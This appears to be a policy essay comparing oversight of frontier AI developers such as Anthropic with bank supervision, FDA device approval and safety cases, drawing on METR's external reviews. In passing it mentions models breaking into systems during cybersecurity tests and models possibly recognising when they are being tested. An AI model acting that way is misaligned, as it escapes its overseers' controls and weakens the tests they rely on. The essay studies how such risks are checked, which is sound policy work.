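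For the November assessment, METR's staff had eleven weeks, about fifteen interviews and a large amount of internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and other work. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). That may well be true, and bank supervisors avoid this drawback of publication by keeping their findings confidential.

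METR has less power over AI companies than a bank supervisor has over banks. The ECB can order a bank to hold more capital until it repairs a model, while METR can only publish a critical review, sometimes only with the company's consent. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without the conflict had checked that person's work. A public regulator would have more authority, but it would have to hire from the same small group of experts, and frontier companies can pay them far more.

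### Expect bias where a figure triggers a constraint

German banks reported lower default estimates when those estimates determined their capital requirements, and borrowers then defaulted more often than predicted. Frontier AI developers seem to have much the same incentive to stay just below the thresholds they set for themselves, because crossing one can oblige a company to add safeguards or answer difficult questions.

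The August report gives one possible example. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

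"Less than 2" and "about 2" are both fair descriptions of 1.97, but readers would interpret them very differently. If the error in such an estimate had a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented figure), there would be a 46% chance that the true value was above 2. Developers could avoid the problem by publishing that probability instead of saying whether they think they are above or below the threshold.

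On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

This is far weaker evidence of bias than the German study, which compared many banks' estimates with actual defaults. This case involves one company and one number, with no later outcome to check it against. METR's own estimate for October was about 2, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. The incentives are also less clear. A bank nearly always saves money by reporting less risk, whereas a company about to sell shares may want investors to believe that its research is speeding up.

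Another difference is that banks can't rewrite the capital formula, while Anthropic can rewrite its thresholds. Between its first and second risk reports, it revised the ones for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A revision may make a threshold clearer or stricter, but a regulator that wants to rely on thresholds would do better to set them itself and have someone other than the developer calculate any figure close to a threshold.

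### Record outcomes

Medical recalls miss many poor predictions, and loan defaults take a year to count, but researchers can compare both with the documentation. Frontier AI has no equivalent data on catastrophic harm, and collecting it would require such harm to occur.

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because there are so few frontier models. If each new model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, 20 models in a row would still cause none about 82% of the time. A run of 20 models without a catastrophe can't rule out a risk as high as 14% per model at the usual 95% confidence level. By contrast, the German banks' supervisors could have pooled data on thousands of borrowers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) relied partly on the fact that people had used Claude Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, which is reasonable evidence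 about that model but not about its successors.

Smaller incidents are the best available substitute. The four break-ins during cybersecurity tests were not catastrophes, but they show how a model behaves when a safeguard fails, and Anthropic could study the transcripts afterwards. If every developer searched its records the same way, researchers could compare incident rates between companies and over time. They would have to adjust for search effort because, as with recalls, a company that looks harder will find more.

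Current law will collect only part of this. Under the RAISE Act, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, so a model that breaks into a computer system and hurts nobody may not qualify. The public will not see the New York reports. The Carnegie report recommends that California make sure companies give the government enough information about serious incidents. Regulators could also publish yearly totals without naming anyone, which would preserve some confidentiality and still show whether incidents were becoming more common.

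### Update after changes

Documentation for a medical or financial model can go out of date when the model changes, and frontier models change much faster. Anthropic's August report described its models as they stood on 15 July, about a month before publication. METR published its review of the misalignment section 97 days after 15 July, and its review of the section on automated research 113 days after. In the meantime, Anthropic had released newer models.

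The FDA's advance approval of specified updates suits medical devices because the retrained software still does the same job. A new frontier model may have abilities nobody planned, so approving the old model provides little evidence about the new one.

Release dates are also a poor trigger for an update. AI companies often use a model internally for some time before releasing it, and they never release some models. If a model helps to build its successor, the risk may begin when employees start using it. In its June progress report, METR (2026) argues that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising for misalignment than reporting on each model at release. The summaries of internal risks that SB 53 requires, normally every three months, already follow this idea, but companies write them themselves and only officials read them.

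A great deal can happen in the three months between regular reviews. A sensible rule would probably combine a fixed schedule with an extra report whenever a company gives its staff a much more capable model.

### Approval before release

Some researchers want governments to approve frontier models before companies can sell them, as the FDA does with medical devices. *Safe before sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, recommends oversight at several stages of development, with the developer responsible for proving that the model is safe. This approach is attractive because a regulator could block a release. Under SB 53, California can fine a company for not publishing its framework, but it can't stop the company from releasing a model.

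If the government copied FDA's 510(k) route, which compares a new product to an older one, risk could build up gradually in frontier models. If a regulator accepted each new model as long as it was no more than 10% riskier than the last, the permitted risk would more than double in eight generations. Premarket approval avoids this by requiring evidence about the product itself, but it depends on a defined use and a trial that measures the relevant harm, and a general-purpose model has neither.

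Approval would also come too late for dangers that arise while a company is still using a model internally. Requiring approval would do harm if it delayed a model that would have helped people, or if only the richest companies could afford the process, as seems to have happened with German banks' internal models.

*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes SB 27, a bill before California's legislature that would limit the share of computing power that companies use for AI research, require minimum spending on safety, and delay the use of new models for AI research. These rules would regulate conduct directly instead of requiring documentation, and they wouldn't depend on a regulator's ability to judge a long report. But they could slow harmless research along with the dangerous kind.

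### Examiners inside the companies

Amodei has proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and has compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. California lawmakers want to require something similar, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, too many social ties to the people it reviews, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. The last objection is the strongest. Small teams can find important faults, as METR's record shows, and rules on conflicts of interest can deal with some of the social ties. But unlike a bank examiner, an evaluator in METR's position can stay only as long as the company allows.

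The OCC's failure to follow up at JPMorgan shows that even bank examiners don't always use their position. A law on resident auditors would need to settle what they can demand, whom they tell, and what happens if the company ignores them. A good way to check on the arrangement after a year or two would be to apply SR 11-7's old test and count the cases in which an auditor's objection led a company to change a model or restrict its use.

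### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each, so a reviewer can follow each claim to its evidence and see where evidence is missing. An ordinary file can list hazards and include test reports without explaining how the tests address the hazards.

FDA adopted safety cases for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids into a patient's body. Between 2005 and 2009 it received about 56,000 reports of problems with the pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. In its final 2014 guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, FDA recommended that manufacturers include a safety case in their 510(k) submissions. In one branch of the safety case, a manufacturer might claim that the pump will not deliver an overdose if its software fails, explain which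 safeguards prevent it, and cite the tests of those safeguards. The pumps set a precedent for safety cases but don't show that they work, because no published study seems to have isolated their effect on recalls or injuries.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the possible arguments that an AI model is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. In its October review, METR in effect accepted the argument from inability and doubted the rest. That argument is the easiest to support with tests, but it weakens as models become more capable, and the tests behind it are becoming less useful.

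An argument also becomes less reliable as it depends on more claims. If a case depended on eight independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all eight were right would be only 66%. Anthropic's August report, which is set out much like a safety case, also makes eight claims, but some of them describe safeguards that would matter only if others were wrong, so this calculation does not quite apply. The claims may still share a weakness, because if models can recognise tests, the evidence about both hidden abilities and misalignment becomes less reliable.

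The most serious warning comes from military aviation. In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably touched a hot pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the fleet, with oversight from the Ministry of Defence and advice from another company, QinetiQ.

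Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review (2009), concluded that the safety case had been the best chance to catch the fault. But the people working on it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the exercise as paperwork. When BAE Systems handed over its work, about 40% of the hazards were still marked "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and the company did not make this clear to its customer.

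Frontier developers also have a reason to assume that their system is safe before they assess it, even without a 30-year record to make them complacent. A company that has spent a fortune on a model wants to release it, and its own staff write the safety case. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that their writers would look for dangers instead of arguing that there were none. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by people who know the system. A 186-page report is unlikely to meet that standard. A regulator could adopt a simpler check, based on the Nimrod's unfinished list, by requiring every frontier report to open with the number of hazards the developer has not resolved.
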